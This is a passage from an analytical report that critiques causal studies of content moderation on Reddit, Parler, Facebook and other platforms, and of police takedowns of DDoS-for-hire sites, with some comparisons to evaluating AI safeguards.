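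Public posts may also become a worse measure of abuse if people make or share deepfakes in private instead. Some 4chan users told each other that they were sharing images through groups on Session, an encrypted messaging app, because they believed the law didn't cover it. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* reports that others are learning to make images in private as the legal risks of sharing them grow. A count of public posts would fall in both cases. It would count as a success for the law if people stopped showing deepfakes to anyone, since they would no longer be doing what the Act prohibits, but people who move to closed groups are still distributing the images.

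## Community quarantines and bans on Reddit

The deepfake study used other sections of the same forum as donors. Reddit offers far more donors because it has thousands of user-run forums, called subreddits, and its staff usually act against one at a time. Unlike an AI model update that reaches every user, action against one subreddit leaves the others under the old rules, so researchers can compare the punished subreddit's time series with data from the others. Their results still disagree, sometimes about the same subreddit in the same months.

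### Three measures against one subreddit

Reddit has three main sanctions for a subreddit that keeps breaking its policies. A quarantine removes the subreddit from search results and from the feeds of people who don't subscribe to it. Visitors must click through a warning to enter, but members can still post. A restriction lets only approved users start new discussions, and a ban permanently closes the subreddit.

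r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump with almost 800,000 subscribers at its peak, went through all three. Reddit quarantined it on 26 June 2019 after repeated reports that members were inciting violence, restricted it on 26 February 2020 and banned it on 29 June 2020. Activity stopped within weeks of the restriction, so the subreddit was already empty when the ban came. An interrupted time series centred on the ban would find no effect on posting there, because there was nothing left to reduce.

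Quarantining one subreddit can also affect the subreddits used as controls. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) compared r/The_Donald with 100 control subreddits, chosen because a high proportion of their users also posted in r/The_Donald. These communities had similar interests and might plausibly have been quarantined themselves, but because they shared members with r/The_Donald, its quarantine could affect them too. Afterwards, 63 of the 100 had a significant drop in newcomers, and only two had a significant rise.

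Chandrasekharan and colleagues see this as early evidence that the quarantine also slowed recruitment to related communities. If they're right, the comparison with the controls understates the quarantine's effect. But if something else was keeping newcomers away from all these subreddits, the comparison correctly removes that influence. Researchers could check whether subreddits with few shared members also lost newcomers.

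Trujillo and Cresci (2022), in *Make Reddit Great Again*, thought it would be too hard to find an independent subreddit that resembled r/The_Donald, so they compared it with its own past instead.

### Two estimates of the same quarantine

Trujillo and Cresci collected more than 15 million posts, covering 30 weeks on either side of the quarantine and of the restriction. They used an interrupted time series to describe the trends and a Bayesian structural time-series model to estimate the size of the effects. Without a trustworthy control series, that model mostly projects the old trend and the weekly cycle forward, so it can't account for outside events.

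They also looked separately at 2,239 "core users", who had posted in the subreddit in each of the 30 weeks before the quarantine. These people were about 1% of all authors but wrote more than half of the comments.

| Study | Measure in r/The_Donald | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Trujillo and Cresci | Daily comments, all users | −10.7% |
| Trujillo and Cresci | People commenting each day, all users | −20.4% |
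| Trujillo and Cresci | Daily comments, core users | −27% |
| Trujillo and Cresci | Share of core users' comments that were severely toxic | −6.4% |
| Chandrasekharan and colleagues | Posts and comments, all users | +3.7% |
| Chandrasekharan and colleagues | Newcomers | −58% |
| Chandrasekharan and colleagues | Use of racist words | No change |

The two studies differ on whether activity rose or fell, largely because they estimated different things. Chandrasekharan and colleagues measured the jump at the time of the quarantine, while Trujillo and Cresci measured the average gap over the next 30 weeks. Activity spiked for about two days after the quarantine and then declined, so both results can be correct. The 3.7% rise was also unremarkable compared with the changes in the control subreddits. The drop in newcomers was much larger than in most controls, which makes it the most convincing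 result in the table.

The estimates for core users are probably too large. Trujillo and Cresci selected people who had been active every week for the seven months before the quarantine, so members of this group could drop out only after it began. A model fitted to the earlier period would therefore predict almost no departures. If 3% of core users lost interest each month for unrelated reasons, their number would average about 10% lower over the next seven months, and this decline would look like an effect of the quarantine. This could explain much of why core users seemed to react more strongly than everyone else. An analyst could test this by selecting core users in the same way at an earlier date and measuring how many left without a quarantine.

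### Whether toxicity rose in the long run

Core users' comments were getting more toxic before the quarantine. Toxicity fell within days of it, then rose again and passed its earlier level after about six months. Trujillo and Cresci conclude that the quarantine strongly reduced toxicity in the short term and strongly increased it in the long term.

The evidence for the long-term increase is weak. Over the full 30 weeks, 12.6% of core users' comments were severely toxic, while the model predicted 13.6% without the quarantine. The claimed increase is relative to the level before the quarantine, but the relevant baseline is the level that the earlier trend predicted for the end of the study. Suppose the toxic share had risen from 12% to 13% before the quarantine and would have reached 14% by the end of the study without it. If the share instead dropped to 11.5% and then climbed to 13.5%, it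 would end above its earlier peak of 13% but still below the 14% expected without the quarantine.

After the initial drop, the share of severely toxic comments rose faster than it had before the quarantine, so it might eventually have overtaken the old trend. But Trump's first impeachment happened during those months, and it could have made his supporters angrier even without the quarantine.

A similar problem affects the results for the restriction. After it, 9.8% of core users' comments in other subreddits were severely toxic, against a predicted 9.5%. The study period included the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd in May 2020, when toxicity surged. Trujillo and Cresci therefore repeated the analysis with only 12 weeks on each side of the restriction. The share of severely toxic comments still increased, but the median toxicity score no longer did. The shorter period still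 covers the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and the study had no control group for measuring how the pandemic changed people's comments.

A higher share of toxic comments doesn't necessarily mean more of them. Multiplying the average number of comments by the toxic share gives about 820 severely toxic comments a day from core users in r/The_Donald after the quarantine, compared with about 1,220 expected without it. In other subreddits after the restriction, the figures are roughly 380 and 395. By this measure there was less abuse on Reddit in both cases, mainly because core users commented less, though some of that decline is the usual drop-off among regular users described above.

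Some of the abuse also moved to a new site, thedonald.win, which many members joined after the restriction. Earlier research that Trujillo and Cresci cite found that the community was less active there than on Reddit, but that its former Reddit users became more toxic.

### What a toxicity score measures

Trujillo and Cresci scored comments with Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates text from 0 to 1, and counted a comment as severely toxic if it scored at least 0.5. They ran the same classifier on comments from before and after the quarantine, so a change in how strictly Reddit enforced its rules couldn't change a given comment's score, though it could change what moderation logs record.

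However, the classifier only scored comments that still existed. If r/The_Donald's moderators deleted more abuse to avoid a ban, the toxic share would fall even if members wrote the same things as before. The quarantine would still have benefited readers, who would see less abuse, but the drop wouldn't show that members had changed.

Perspective's severe toxicity score reflects how hateful, aggressive or disrespectful a comment is, not how much harm it does. A calmly worded racist argument may score lower than a furious complaint about Reddit's staff. Chandrasekharan and colleagues measured racism more directly, by counting uses of 100 racist terms taken from posts in a different subreddit, which Reddit had banned. One of them read 100 posts from r/The_Donald that contained a listed term and judged 82 to be racist. This check doesn't show how many racist posts the list missed. If members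 had switched to new code words while becoming more racist, the count could have stayed the same.

Chandrasekharan and colleagues conclude that quarantining r/The_Donald did not change existing users' racism, and they found the same for misogyny in r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist subreddit that Reddit quarantined in 2018. But they calculated the rates of racism and misogyny from everyone's posts, including those of newcomers, whose numbers had fallen by more than half. If newcomers to r/The_Donald had used racist words less often than regulars, losing them would have raised the rate, and a flat rate would mean that regulars had started using racist words slightly less often. Tracking the same people before and after the quarantine would show whether they did.

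A change in what users discuss can also affect the measure. The use of misogynistic words in r/TheRedPill dipped slightly just after its quarantine because members were discussing the quarantine itself, and later returned to normal. An AI company that scored users' prompts in the week after a controversial update could easily mistake a similar dip for a change in behaviour.

### The Great Ban and the people who stayed

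Reddit banned r/The_Donald and about 2,000 other subreddits at the same time, in what became known as the Great Ban. Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, studied 16,540 regular members of the 15 most popular banned subreddits. Nobody can post in a banned subreddit, so the researchers compared these members' comments elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before and after the ban.

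The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured the change in these members' behaviour and subtracted the change among about 17,000 users of three large subreddits (r/politics, r/worldnews and r/AskReddit) who hadn't commented in the banned ones.

After the ban, 15.6% of the moderated users stopped commenting on Reddit, compared with about 2% of the comparison users. The ban probably didn't cause all of this difference. In the months before the ban, the comparison users had averaged about 1,090 comments each, more than twice as many as the moderated users made outside the banned subreddits, and heavy users are less likely to stop commenting. r/The_Donald's members had also been leaving since the restriction in February, and anyone who gave up on Reddit in April or May would count as having left after the ban. Other users who appeared to leave may have opened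 new accounts.

The users who stayed became slightly less toxic. Cima and colleagues scored comments with Detoxify, an open-source classifier. The stayers' average score fell from 0.147 to 0.141, while the comparison group's fell from 0.120 to 0.119. They estimated that the ban reduced the stayers' toxicity by 4.1%.

An average like this can also improve just because the worst users leave. Suppose ten people each post 100 comments a month. Nine of them write 10 toxic comments each, and the tenth writes 50, so 14% of all comments are toxic. If the tenth person leaves, the share falls to 10%, although the other nine behave as before.

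The people who left after the Great Ban had averaged 0.167, so the average for all the moderated users before the ban was about 0.150. Their departure alone would have lowered that average to 0.147. Comparing everyone before the ban with those who remained afterwards would show a 6% fall, about a third of it due to departures.

Cima and colleagues avoided this mistake by comparing the comments of users who stayed with those same users' earlier comments. The 4.1% therefore applies only to people who were willing to stay. When an abusive user leaves, the effect on misuse beyond Reddit depends on what that person does next.

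In Cima and colleagues' study, 5% of users became much more toxic, with scores that rose by more than 0.1. The paper reports this as an increase of over 70%, which is misleading because 0.1 is about 70% of the average user's score, not of these users' own scores. Someone who went from 0.30 to 0.41 would be in this group with an increase of 37%.

The researchers interpret the largest increases as resentment of the ban. They point out that among users whose scores changed by more than 0.25, increases outweighed decreases in 11 of the 15 banned subreddits. However, scores can't fall below zero, so a typical user at 0.147 could rise by 0.25 but not fall by that much. Random variation would therefore produce more large increases than large decreases, and most of the extreme changes in the comparison group were also increases.

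Around 0.2% of users in the comparison group showed extreme changes, compared with almost 6% in the worst-affected banned subreddit. Some of that difference may be noise, because the moderated users wrote about half as many comments after the ban, which makes their averages less stable. But Cima and colleagues found the same pattern among people who commented a lot both before and after the ban, so some users probably did react badly. Their impact was limited, since only 16% of the users who stayed increased both their toxicity and their activity.

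### Breaking a rule and being moderated for it

These studies look at whole communities, but moderators more often act against a single comment. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) examines whether people behave better after moderators remove one of their comments. It studies ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Its moderators removed 22,788 comments between January 2015 and March 2018.

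The researchers first ran an interrupted time series on each user's ten comments before a removal and ten after it. Rule-breaking and swearing both fell. But a removal always follows a broken rule, and people may break rules when they are at their angriest, so they might have calmed down even if no moderator had noticed. This is regression to the mean again, and a longer time series wouldn't solve it, because every removal would still follow an offence.

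Srinivasan and colleagues separated the effect of removing a comment from the effect of cooling off by using the delay before moderators act, which is more than two hours in about 40% of cases. Suppose Ann and Ben each break a rule at noon. A moderator removes Ann's comment at 2 pm, but Ben's stays up until 2.30. The researchers compare Ann's last comment before 2 pm with her first one after it. They do the same for Ben, provided that his later comment came before 2.30. Both have had two hours to cool off, but only Ann has had a comment removed. If Ann improves more than Ben, the removal is the likely reason.

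This "delayed feedback" comparison supported only part of the first result. Rule-breaking fell more among people like Ann, both in the discussion where they had broken the rule (1,139 matched pairs) and in other discussions (775 pairs). Swearing didn't fall significantly more, so it may have dropped in the time series because people calmed down by themselves.

The comparison is valid only if the length of the delay is unrelated to how the person is behaving. If moderators get to the most hostile users first, Ann and Ben aren't alike. Srinivasan and colleagues matched people with nearly equal delays and found that the two groups had broken rules at similar rates before the removal, which is some evidence that this condition holds. The results apply only to people who keep commenting during the delay, and they cover only the next comment.

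The measure of rule-breaking is a bigger concern. Srinivasan and colleagues counted a comment as breaking the rules if moderators eventually removed it. A moderator who opens a discussion to remove Ann's comment may also notice and remove others she has already posted there, but may not return to see what she writes next. Her recorded rule-breaking would then fall even if she hadn't changed. Comparing her with Ben doesn't remove this bias, because both of his comments were online before the moderator dealt with him. The bias should matter less in other discussions, where rule-breaking also fell, but swearing, which the researchers counted with a word list, showed no clear improvement.

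An AI company could use the same method to evaluate warnings that reach users hours or days after an offence. It wouldn't work for a filter that refuses a request immediately, because no time would pass between the request and the refusal.

### Parler's return with stricter rules

The rule change at Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, resembles an AI update more closely than Reddit's sanctions do because it applied to everyone at once. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Apple and Google removed Parler from their app stores and Amazon stopped hosting it. Parler returned about a month later with stricter rules.

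Kumarswamy, Singhal and Nilizadeh (2025), in *Causal Insights into Parler's Content Moderation Shift*, used Perspective to score Parler posts from about 11 months on either side of the site's shutdown. They compared these with a random sample of English-language Twitter posts to account for outside events. Before the shutdown, Parler's average toxicity score was 0.106 higher than Twitter's. Afterwards, it fell by 0.081 relative to Twitter's, closing most of the gap. Threats, insults and profanity also fell. The researchers conclude that Parler's new moderation rules reduced toxicity.

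The drop is large, but the outage makes it hard to say how much of it was due to the rules. People who wanted an unmoderated network had a month to settle on another one, and the rules gave them a reason not to come back. The researchers began with a sample of 4 million users but could collect later posts from only 432,654, or 11%. The others had deleted their accounts, changed their usernames, made their accounts private or stopped posting. After the Great Ban, the departure of 16% of users would have accounted for a third of the fall in a simple before-and-after comparison. Far more users were missing on Parler, so even a modest difference between them and those who remained could change the average substantially.

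Comparing the same people's posts before and after the shutdown would remove this problem, but it would estimate the effect only on those who accepted the new rules. Some of them might also have behaved differently because the people they often argued with, or their most extreme friends, had left. The shutdown could have had this effect even if Parler had returned with its old rules.

Twitter is also a doubtful control. The period before the shutdown included the 2020 election and the Capitol attack, which probably affected a network devoted to conservative politics much more than a random sample of tweets. As those events receded, toxicity would have fallen further on Parler than on Twitter even without new rules. Twitter was also changing its own moderation, and it suspended Trump's account in the same month that Parler went offline. The Twitter sample included 24 million posts from before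 the shutdown but fewer than 10 million from after it.

A policy change without an outage makes a better test. *Vertical Governance of Online Speech* (McRae, 2025) studied Google's July 2022 update to its app store rules, which pressured social networks to remove threats and some kinds of misinformation. Gettr, Truth Social and Gab all stayed online. Gettr was already in the store and Truth Social wanted to be, so both had a reason to respond. Gab, a similar network, had no reason to because Google had removed it in 2017.

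McRae followed 62,000 users who were active both before and after the update, and compared changes among more and less threatening users across the three networks. Threatening content on Gettr and Truth Social fell, relative to Gab, by 40–60% of its earlier average for each standard deviation in how threatening a user's earlier posts had been. People who used both Gettr and Gab didn't seem to move their threats to Gab.

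Truth Social had launched only five months before the update, which left little time to identify its most threatening users. Some of those identified were probably just more threatening than usual in those months and would have become less so anyway. If McRae had a longer record for Gab's users, they would show less of this decline, and the comparison would overstate the effect on Truth Social. Gettr had been running for a year and also showed a substantial fall, so this decline is unlikely to explain the whole result.

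## Facebook's removal of vaccine misinformation

McRae could use Gab as a comparison, but Facebook's ban on vaccine misinformation applied to every user at once, leaving no comparison group. In *The efficacy of Facebook’s vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023) therefore forecast anti-vaccine activity from earlier activity on Facebook, and used pro-vaccine pages and groups to account for outside events. They found far fewer anti-vaccine posts than forecast, but no clear fall in the reactions, comments and shares those posts received. The first result is fairly convincing. The second is weaker evidence that the policy failed than it seems, because Covid-19 vaccines became available just as the policy began.

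### A policy in stages

Facebook was limiting vaccine misinformation before it started removing it. Its *Combatting Vaccine Misinformation* (2019) announced that groups and pages spreading vaccine misinformation would rank lower in feeds and search results. In October 2020, the company banned ads that discourage vaccination. On 18 November, it removed Stop Mandatory Vaccination, a page with over 360,000 members, for breaking its rules on the QAnon conspiracy theory.

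Facebook introduced the ban in two steps. On 3 December 2020, it said it would remove debunked claims about Covid-19 vaccines, such as the claim that they contain microchips (Los Angeles Times, *Facebook says it will remove COVID-19 vaccine misinformation*, 2020). On 8 February 2021, it extended the ban to false claims about vaccines in general. Rosen (2020) wrote in a company post with later updates, *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, that enforcement would start immediately and expand over the following weeks. Facebook also began requiring some group administrators to approve every post.

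Broniatowski and colleagues count everything after 15 November 2020 as the policy period, so they estimate the combined effect of all these removals, on top of the lower ranking that had begun in 2019. They also tried start dates from August 2020 to February 2021, and none explained the data better.

### A forecast from one year of data

The researchers used CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for tracking public posts, to find English-language pages and groups that mainly discussed vaccines. Only administrators can post on a page, while any member can post in a group. The sample had 114 anti-vaccine and 102 pro-vaccine pages, but 92 anti-vaccine groups and only eight pro-vaccine ones.

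For each type, the researchers fitted an ARIMA model to the 52 weeks before the policy. It predicts each week's value from the preceding weeks and from its own recent errors. Unlike a segmented regression, it doesn't fit a second line to the later data. They simulated 1,000 possible continuations of the series until February 2022, then compared the average forecast with the actual values.

They then compared anti-vaccine pages, which published 49% as many posts as forecast, with pro-vaccine pages, which published 72% as many. Dividing 0.49 by 0.72 gives 0.68, so anti-vaccine posts fell by 32% relative to pro-vaccine posts.

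A year of data is little to base a 67-week forecast on, especially a year that included the start of a pandemic. The estimated falls in posting, 68% for anti-vaccine groups and 51% for anti-vaccine pages, depend heavily on that forecast because the raw counts did not fall. Groups posted about 3,450 times a week after the policy began, compared with 3,100 in the year before, and pages posted about 1,650 times a week in both periods. The forecasts were roughly three times the previous year's average for groups and twice the average for pages. (This is approximate because the model used logarithms of posts per page or group.) If posting had levelled off by itself, the estimates would wrongly attribute the difference to the policy. That seems unlikely in a year when vaccines dominated the news, so there were probably fewer posts than there would have been without the policy.

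The sample may exaggerate the fall because the researchers picked pages and groups that were posting a lot about vaccines just before 15 November 2020. Some would have gone quiet anyway, and new ones couldn't enter the sample to replace them, just as nobody new could join the set of r/The_Donald's core users. The pro-vaccine pages were chosen the same way, so comparing the two sides should remove some of this decline.

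### Posts fell, but engagement may not have

By the end of February 2022, 37 of the anti-vaccine pages (32%) and 28 of the anti-vaccine groups (30%) were gone. Twelve of the pro-vaccine pages and three of the eight pro-vaccine groups were also gone. The table shows what happened to posts and engagement, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Anti-vaccine, against its forecast | Pro-vaccine, against its forecast | Anti-vaccine relative to pro-vaccine |
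|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on pages | −51% (−55 to −47) | −28% (−33 to −24) | −32% (−39 to −24) |
| Posts in groups | −68% (−73 to −62) | +15% (−8 to +45) | −72% (−79 to −63) |
| Engagement on pages | −27% (−72 to +90) | −22% (−31 to −12) | −6% (−64 to +145) |
| Engagement in groups | +33% (+5 to +69) | +9% (−3 to +23) | +22% (−6 to +56) |

The result for engagement on anti-vaccine pages is close to uninformative, because this study would probably have missed an effect even if the policy had halved engagement there. The paper's heading for these results, that engagement "matched or exceeded prepolicy expectations", is therefore too strong for the pages. The evidence on groups is better. Engagement in anti-vaccine groups was above the forecast, and the comparison with eight pro-vaccine groups makes a large fall unlikely, provided that those eight are a fair comparison.

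An earlier version of the study, *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (Broniatowski, Gu and colleagues, 2022), reported that engagement on anti-vaccine pages had fallen by a statistically significant 37% on average, though it repeatedly recovered. The published version, which has a smaller sample and uses a different statistical test, also estimates a fall, but not a statistically significant one.

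Both versions also cover only part of Facebook. Gizmodo describes an internal Facebook study from March 2021 that found at least 913 anti-vaccine groups, about ten times as many as in the published sample. In Hendrix (2022), *Researchers find evidence Facebook policy to prevent vaccine misinformation produced only temporary progress*, the information scientist Mor Naaman says that without Facebook's data it would be hard to tell how much activity had moved to private groups. Renée DiResta, who studies anti-vaccine misinformation, says the discussion was moving into general right-wing groups. The sample leaves out such groups because it includes only those where at least 20% of recent posts mentioned vaccines.

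To check for such moves, Broniatowski and colleagues drew a second sample in July 2021. Engagement in its anti-vaccine groups was comparable to levels before the policy. They think the policy may have shifted engagement instead of reducing it. But this sample contains only groups still active eight months into the policy, so its engagement would probably be high even if many other groups had become inactive.

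### Why removing more doesn't mean people saw less

In August 2021, Facebook reported taking down over 20 million items of false content about Covid-19 and vaccines. This number can't show whether the policy worked, because a company that removes a fixed share of false posts will remove more when people write more false posts. It also doesn't measure how many people saw the posts before Facebook removed them.

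Even a real fall in the number of posts may barely change what people see. If ten posts get 90 reactions each and another 90 get one each, deleting 50 of the unpopular posts halves the number of posts but cuts total reactions by only 5%. Vaccine content on Facebook was very concentrated. D.C. Office of the Attorney General (2024), which obtained about 20 internal studies from Facebook's parent company, Meta, reports that in one segment of users, 111 accounts produced half of the vaccine-hesitant content that people viewed.

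In the anti-vaccine groups, each post that appeared under the policy drew about four times as much engagement as forecast. This could mean that Facebook missed the popular posts, that readers moved to whatever remained, or that the vaccine rollout made everyone more interested in the subject.

Engagement also differs from exposure. CrowdTangle's engagement figures count only what people did with a post, so they include angry corrections but miss anyone who read a false claim and believed it without clicking anything. Views, which Meta's internal studies measured, would be a much better outcome to use.

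Facebook's rules also targeted a narrower set of posts than the study measured. Meta (2022) listed 80 false claims that it removed, so a true but misleading story about a death after vaccination could stay up. The study counted engagement with everything in the anti-vaccine pages and groups, so Facebook could have enforced its rules perfectly without reducing that total by much. The posts it allowed may still have done harm. According to VaccineNation, a 2024 study in *Science* found that the best predictor of how much a story put people off vaccines was how strongly it implied that they carried health risks.

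Meta doesn't seem to have replied publicly to the estimates by Broniatowski and colleagues. When the internal studies came out, it said that staff had written them for colleagues who understood their limitations, and that the studies might not be representative. That is a fair caution about individual figures, but Meta could address it by publishing weekly view counts for the content it banned.

### The vaccine rollout

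The forecast assumes that the year before the policy is a good guide to the 15 months after it. But nobody could get an approved Covid-19 vaccine in Britain or the US during that year, and hundreds of millions of people were offered one soon afterwards. MPR News' *Facebook bans debunked claims about COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) reported that Facebook extended its policy because the vaccine rollout was about to begin.

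Greater interest in vaccines could hide a real benefit of the policy. If the vaccine rollout would have doubled engagement in anti-vaccine groups and the policy then cut it by a third, engagement would end up 33% above the forecast, which is the increase the study found.

The pro-vaccine series is meant to account for this, since vaccine news affects both sides. *COVID-19 Vaccine Fact-Checking Posts on Facebook* found that health pages posted vaccine fact-checks most often when the vaccine arrived in December 2020 and when boosters arrived in August 2021. If the rollout had doubled interest on both sides, engagement in pro-vaccine groups should have risen by far more than 9%. This is some evidence against the example above, but it comes from eight groups that together published only about 100 posts a week before the policy. The two sides may also have reacted differently, because people who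 want a vaccine may lose interest after getting one, while a mandate can keep opponents angry for months.

The lead researcher and colleagues used a similar design in a later paper, *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski, Zhong et al., 2025), and were more explicit about this assumption. They wrote that a causal reading requires events such as the rollout to have affected all groups equally. They called the absence of an effect "statistically inconclusive", a description that also fits the engagement results on Facebook.

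They treat an increase in misinformation as a clear sign of failure, and argue that an outside event is unlikely to have hidden a success because it would have had to coincide with the policy, affect mainly vaccine sceptics and last a long time. But the vaccine rollout and the mandates that followed could plausibly meet all three conditions.

The vaccine rollout also complicates the finding that the remaining posts became more misleading. On anti-vaccine pages, the odds of a post being about severe reactions to Covid-19 vaccines rose by 41% relative to the earlier trend, but people would probably have discussed such reactions less before the vaccines were in general use. Several misleading topics also became more common in anti-vaccine groups, but they increased even more in pro-vaccine groups, so Broniatowski and colleagues don't attribute those increases to the policy.

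### A comparison series that the policy also affected

Broniatowski and colleagues call the pro-vaccine pages and groups an "ideal nonequivalent control group" because Facebook's policy didn't target them. But they also conclude that Facebook removed pro-vaccine content. If so, the policy affected the comparison series too, and dividing by that series understates the effect on anti-vaccine posts.

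The estimate for pages depends on why pro-vaccine posts fell by 28%. If Facebook's filters wrongly removed them, the policy reduced anti-vaccine posts by the full 51%. If pro-vaccine administrators were simply posting less, for reasons that applied equally to anti-vaccine administrators, the reduction was 32%. The true effect could easily lie between the two. Public data can't settle much of this, but Facebook's records of which posts it deleted would.

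Other measures could have raised the comparison series. On the day Facebook extended the ban, it also announced a worldwide campaign that included $120 million in ad credits for health ministries, charities and UN agencies (Jin, 2021, *Reaching Billions of People With COVID-19 Vaccine Information*). If that raised engagement with pro-vaccine pages, engagement with anti-vaccine pages would look lower by comparison even if it hadn't changed.

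Engagement on pro-vaccine pages isn't necessarily pro-vaccine either. The D.C. Office of the Attorney General reports that Meta's researchers found vaccine-hesitant comments to be "rampant", with a high concentration of misleading ones under health authorities' posts. Each of those comments would count as engagement with the health authority, so deleting them would lower the comparison series and make the policy look less effective against anti-vaccine pages.

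*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) lists several worldwide changes that Facebook made to its feed algorithm between 29 September and 21 October 2020, shortly before the policy began. If some of these changes temporarily reduced engagement, the forecast for the next 15 months would start too low.

### Whether Facebook's design let people get round removals

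Broniatowski and colleagues attribute their results to how Facebook connects pages, groups and feeds. Administrators of anti-vaccine pages link to each other's pages, so someone who loses one page can find others. Pages can also run groups, where members share the same link in several places at once, so other copies remain if Facebook deletes one. Posts that attract reactions appear higher in people's feeds. On this account, people still wanted the material after the removals and had many ways to reach it.

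The study shows that these routes existed, but not that the removals made people use them more. Relative to the earlier trend, the odds that a post linked to another anti-vaccine page fell by 70%. Near-simultaneous sharing, in which the same link appeared in two places within 33 seconds, fell by 59%. The researchers reply that the anti-vaccine pages remained connected and that new groups reconnected parts of the network that had separated. But a network can stay connected through very few links, even if hardly anyone follows them.

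The evidence from feeds also has another plausible explanation. In September 2020, Facebook stopped counting angry reactions when ranking posts. The odds of an angry reaction on anti-vaccine pages then fell by half, while other reactions became more common. The researchers suggest that users had worked around the change. However, Broniatowski and colleagues found in their 2022 version that stories of deaths and injuries after vaccination drew many "sad" reactions. Such stories became more common once vaccination began, so readers could have reacted this way without thinking about the algorithm.

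The researchers also built a simulation, which matched the later data best when they assumed that removals moved demand to the remaining pages and groups. A simulation in which the rollout increased demand might match just as well. Links to the less moderated sites BitChute, Rumble and Gab roughly tripled, which is better evidence of adaptation. But YouTube and Twitter were also removing Covid-19 misinformation by then, so people may have been responding to their removals rather than Facebook's.

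If the explanation is right, moderation should work even less well on Twitter, where any account can share posts from any other. Broniatowski and colleagues found that vaccine-sceptical communities' share of sampled tweets grew from about 25% to about 60% by the end of 2022. This fits the prediction, but Twitter also differed from Facebook in its users, rules and enforcement, which could also explain the growth.

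Facebook's removal of dozens of anti-vaccine pages and groups would allow a more direct test, because the data already show which pages linked to which. If engagement jumped on pages linked to a removed page or group soon after its removal, but not on similar unlinked pages, that would be good evidence that people were following the links. The rollout couldn't easily explain the difference, since it affected linked and unlinked pages alike.

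## Police takedowns of websites that sell denial-of-service attacks

Facebook's policy began only once, so nobody can check how it would have worked without a vaccine rollout. Police have repeatedly seized "booters", websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. Such an attack floods a target with traffic until it stops responding. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and a typical attack lasts five to ten minutes. Customers use the attacks to disconnect opponents from online games or to disrupt school exams, and police think many are minors.

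Booters, the websites that sell these attacks, are unusually useful for studying adaptation because police act on known dates and several organisations count attacks in different ways. Adaptation is part of a takedown's effect, just as it is part of a safeguard's. Attacks seem to fall for several weeks after large takedowns, but it is less clear how much of the drop the police caused, because they often act just before Christmas.

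### Two waves of seizures

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied the largest campaign up to that time. On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating. On 5 May 2023, US authorities seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had lost a domain in December and come back.

Police also arrested seven people around the time of the December wave. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought search adverts warning that such attacks are illegal and ran fake booters that showed a warning to people who had signed up. The estimates therefore cover the whole campaign and can't isolate the effect of the seizures.

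Many booters use reflection attacks, which rely on an internet protocol called UDP. The booter sends small requests to badly configured servers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send much larger replies to the victim. Other attacks send traffic straight to the victim, often over another protocol, TCP.

Vu and colleagues used four incomplete sources of attack data. Hopscotch and AmpPot are networks of decoy servers that look exploitable and log the requests they receive. They record only reflection attacks that use the decoys. The security company Netscout collects its customers' alerts about UDP and TCP attacks, but only those of medium or high severity, so its data omit many of the short, weak attacks that booters sell. About three quarters of booters publish a running total of their attacks, which the researchers recorded every Monday. These totals cover every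 type of attack, but the booters' owners could inflate them.

The police seizures did not lead any of these organisations to change how they counted attacks, whereas an AI company that ships new monitoring along with a filter changes how it counts misuse.

### The model and its estimates

The researchers added up attacks by week from July 2021 to June 2023 and fitted a negative binomial regression, a relative of the Poisson model that allows for over-dispersion. In simplified form:

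**log(expected attacks in week t) = a + b·t + s_m + c·D_t**

Here a is the starting level, b is the weekly growth and s_m is an adjustment for calendar month m. D_t equals 1 in the weeks when the takedown is assumed to have an effect and 0 otherwise. The full model has a separate c for each wave and another for Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Because the model uses logarithms, a coefficient c multiplies the expected count by e^c. Hopscotch's coefficient for the December wave was −0.499, which multiplies the expected count by 0.61, a 39% fall. The table shows the other coefficients converted in the same way, with 95% intervals in brackets.

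| Source | December 2022 wave | May 2023 wave | Christmas 2021, no takedown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch (UDP) | −39% (−62 to −3) | +27% (−27 to +121) | −37% (−58 to −4) |
| AmpPot (UDP) | −43% (−63 to −13) | −33% (−58 to +9) | +24% (−14 to +79) |
| Netscout, UDP | −16% (−26 to −4) | +3% (−10 to +17) | −18% (−26 to −8) |
| Netscout, TCP | −1% (−8 to +6) | +3% (−4 to +11) | −20% (−26 to −15) |
| Booters' own totals (all types) | −13% (−20 to −5) | 0% (−9 to +9) | −9% (−18 to +1) |

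Vu and colleagues report that the December wave cut global attacks by 20–40% for about six weeks at most. In all three sources that separate UDP from TCP attacks, the fall was statistically significant only for UDP. That fits a takedown of booters, which rely heavily on reflection. The May wave had no significant effect in any source.

### An ordinary Christmas

The last column weakens the evidence that the December wave reduced attacks. By Hopscotch's count, attacks fell almost as much at Christmas 2021 as they did after the takedown a year later. Netscout's UDP count fell slightly more in 2021. If 2021 was an ordinary Christmas, the takedown added almost nothing to the fall in those two counts and only a few percentage points to the fall in the booters' own totals. Only AmpPot shows a large difference between the two years.

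The researchers accept that Christmas may account for some of the fall, and they call their estimate an upper bound. They still think the takedown probably contributed, because attacks fell in all four datasets in 2022 but not in 2021, and because Netscout's UDP count reached its lowest level after the takedown. The agreement between the datasets is some evidence for this, but the low UDP count is less informative if the count was already falling.

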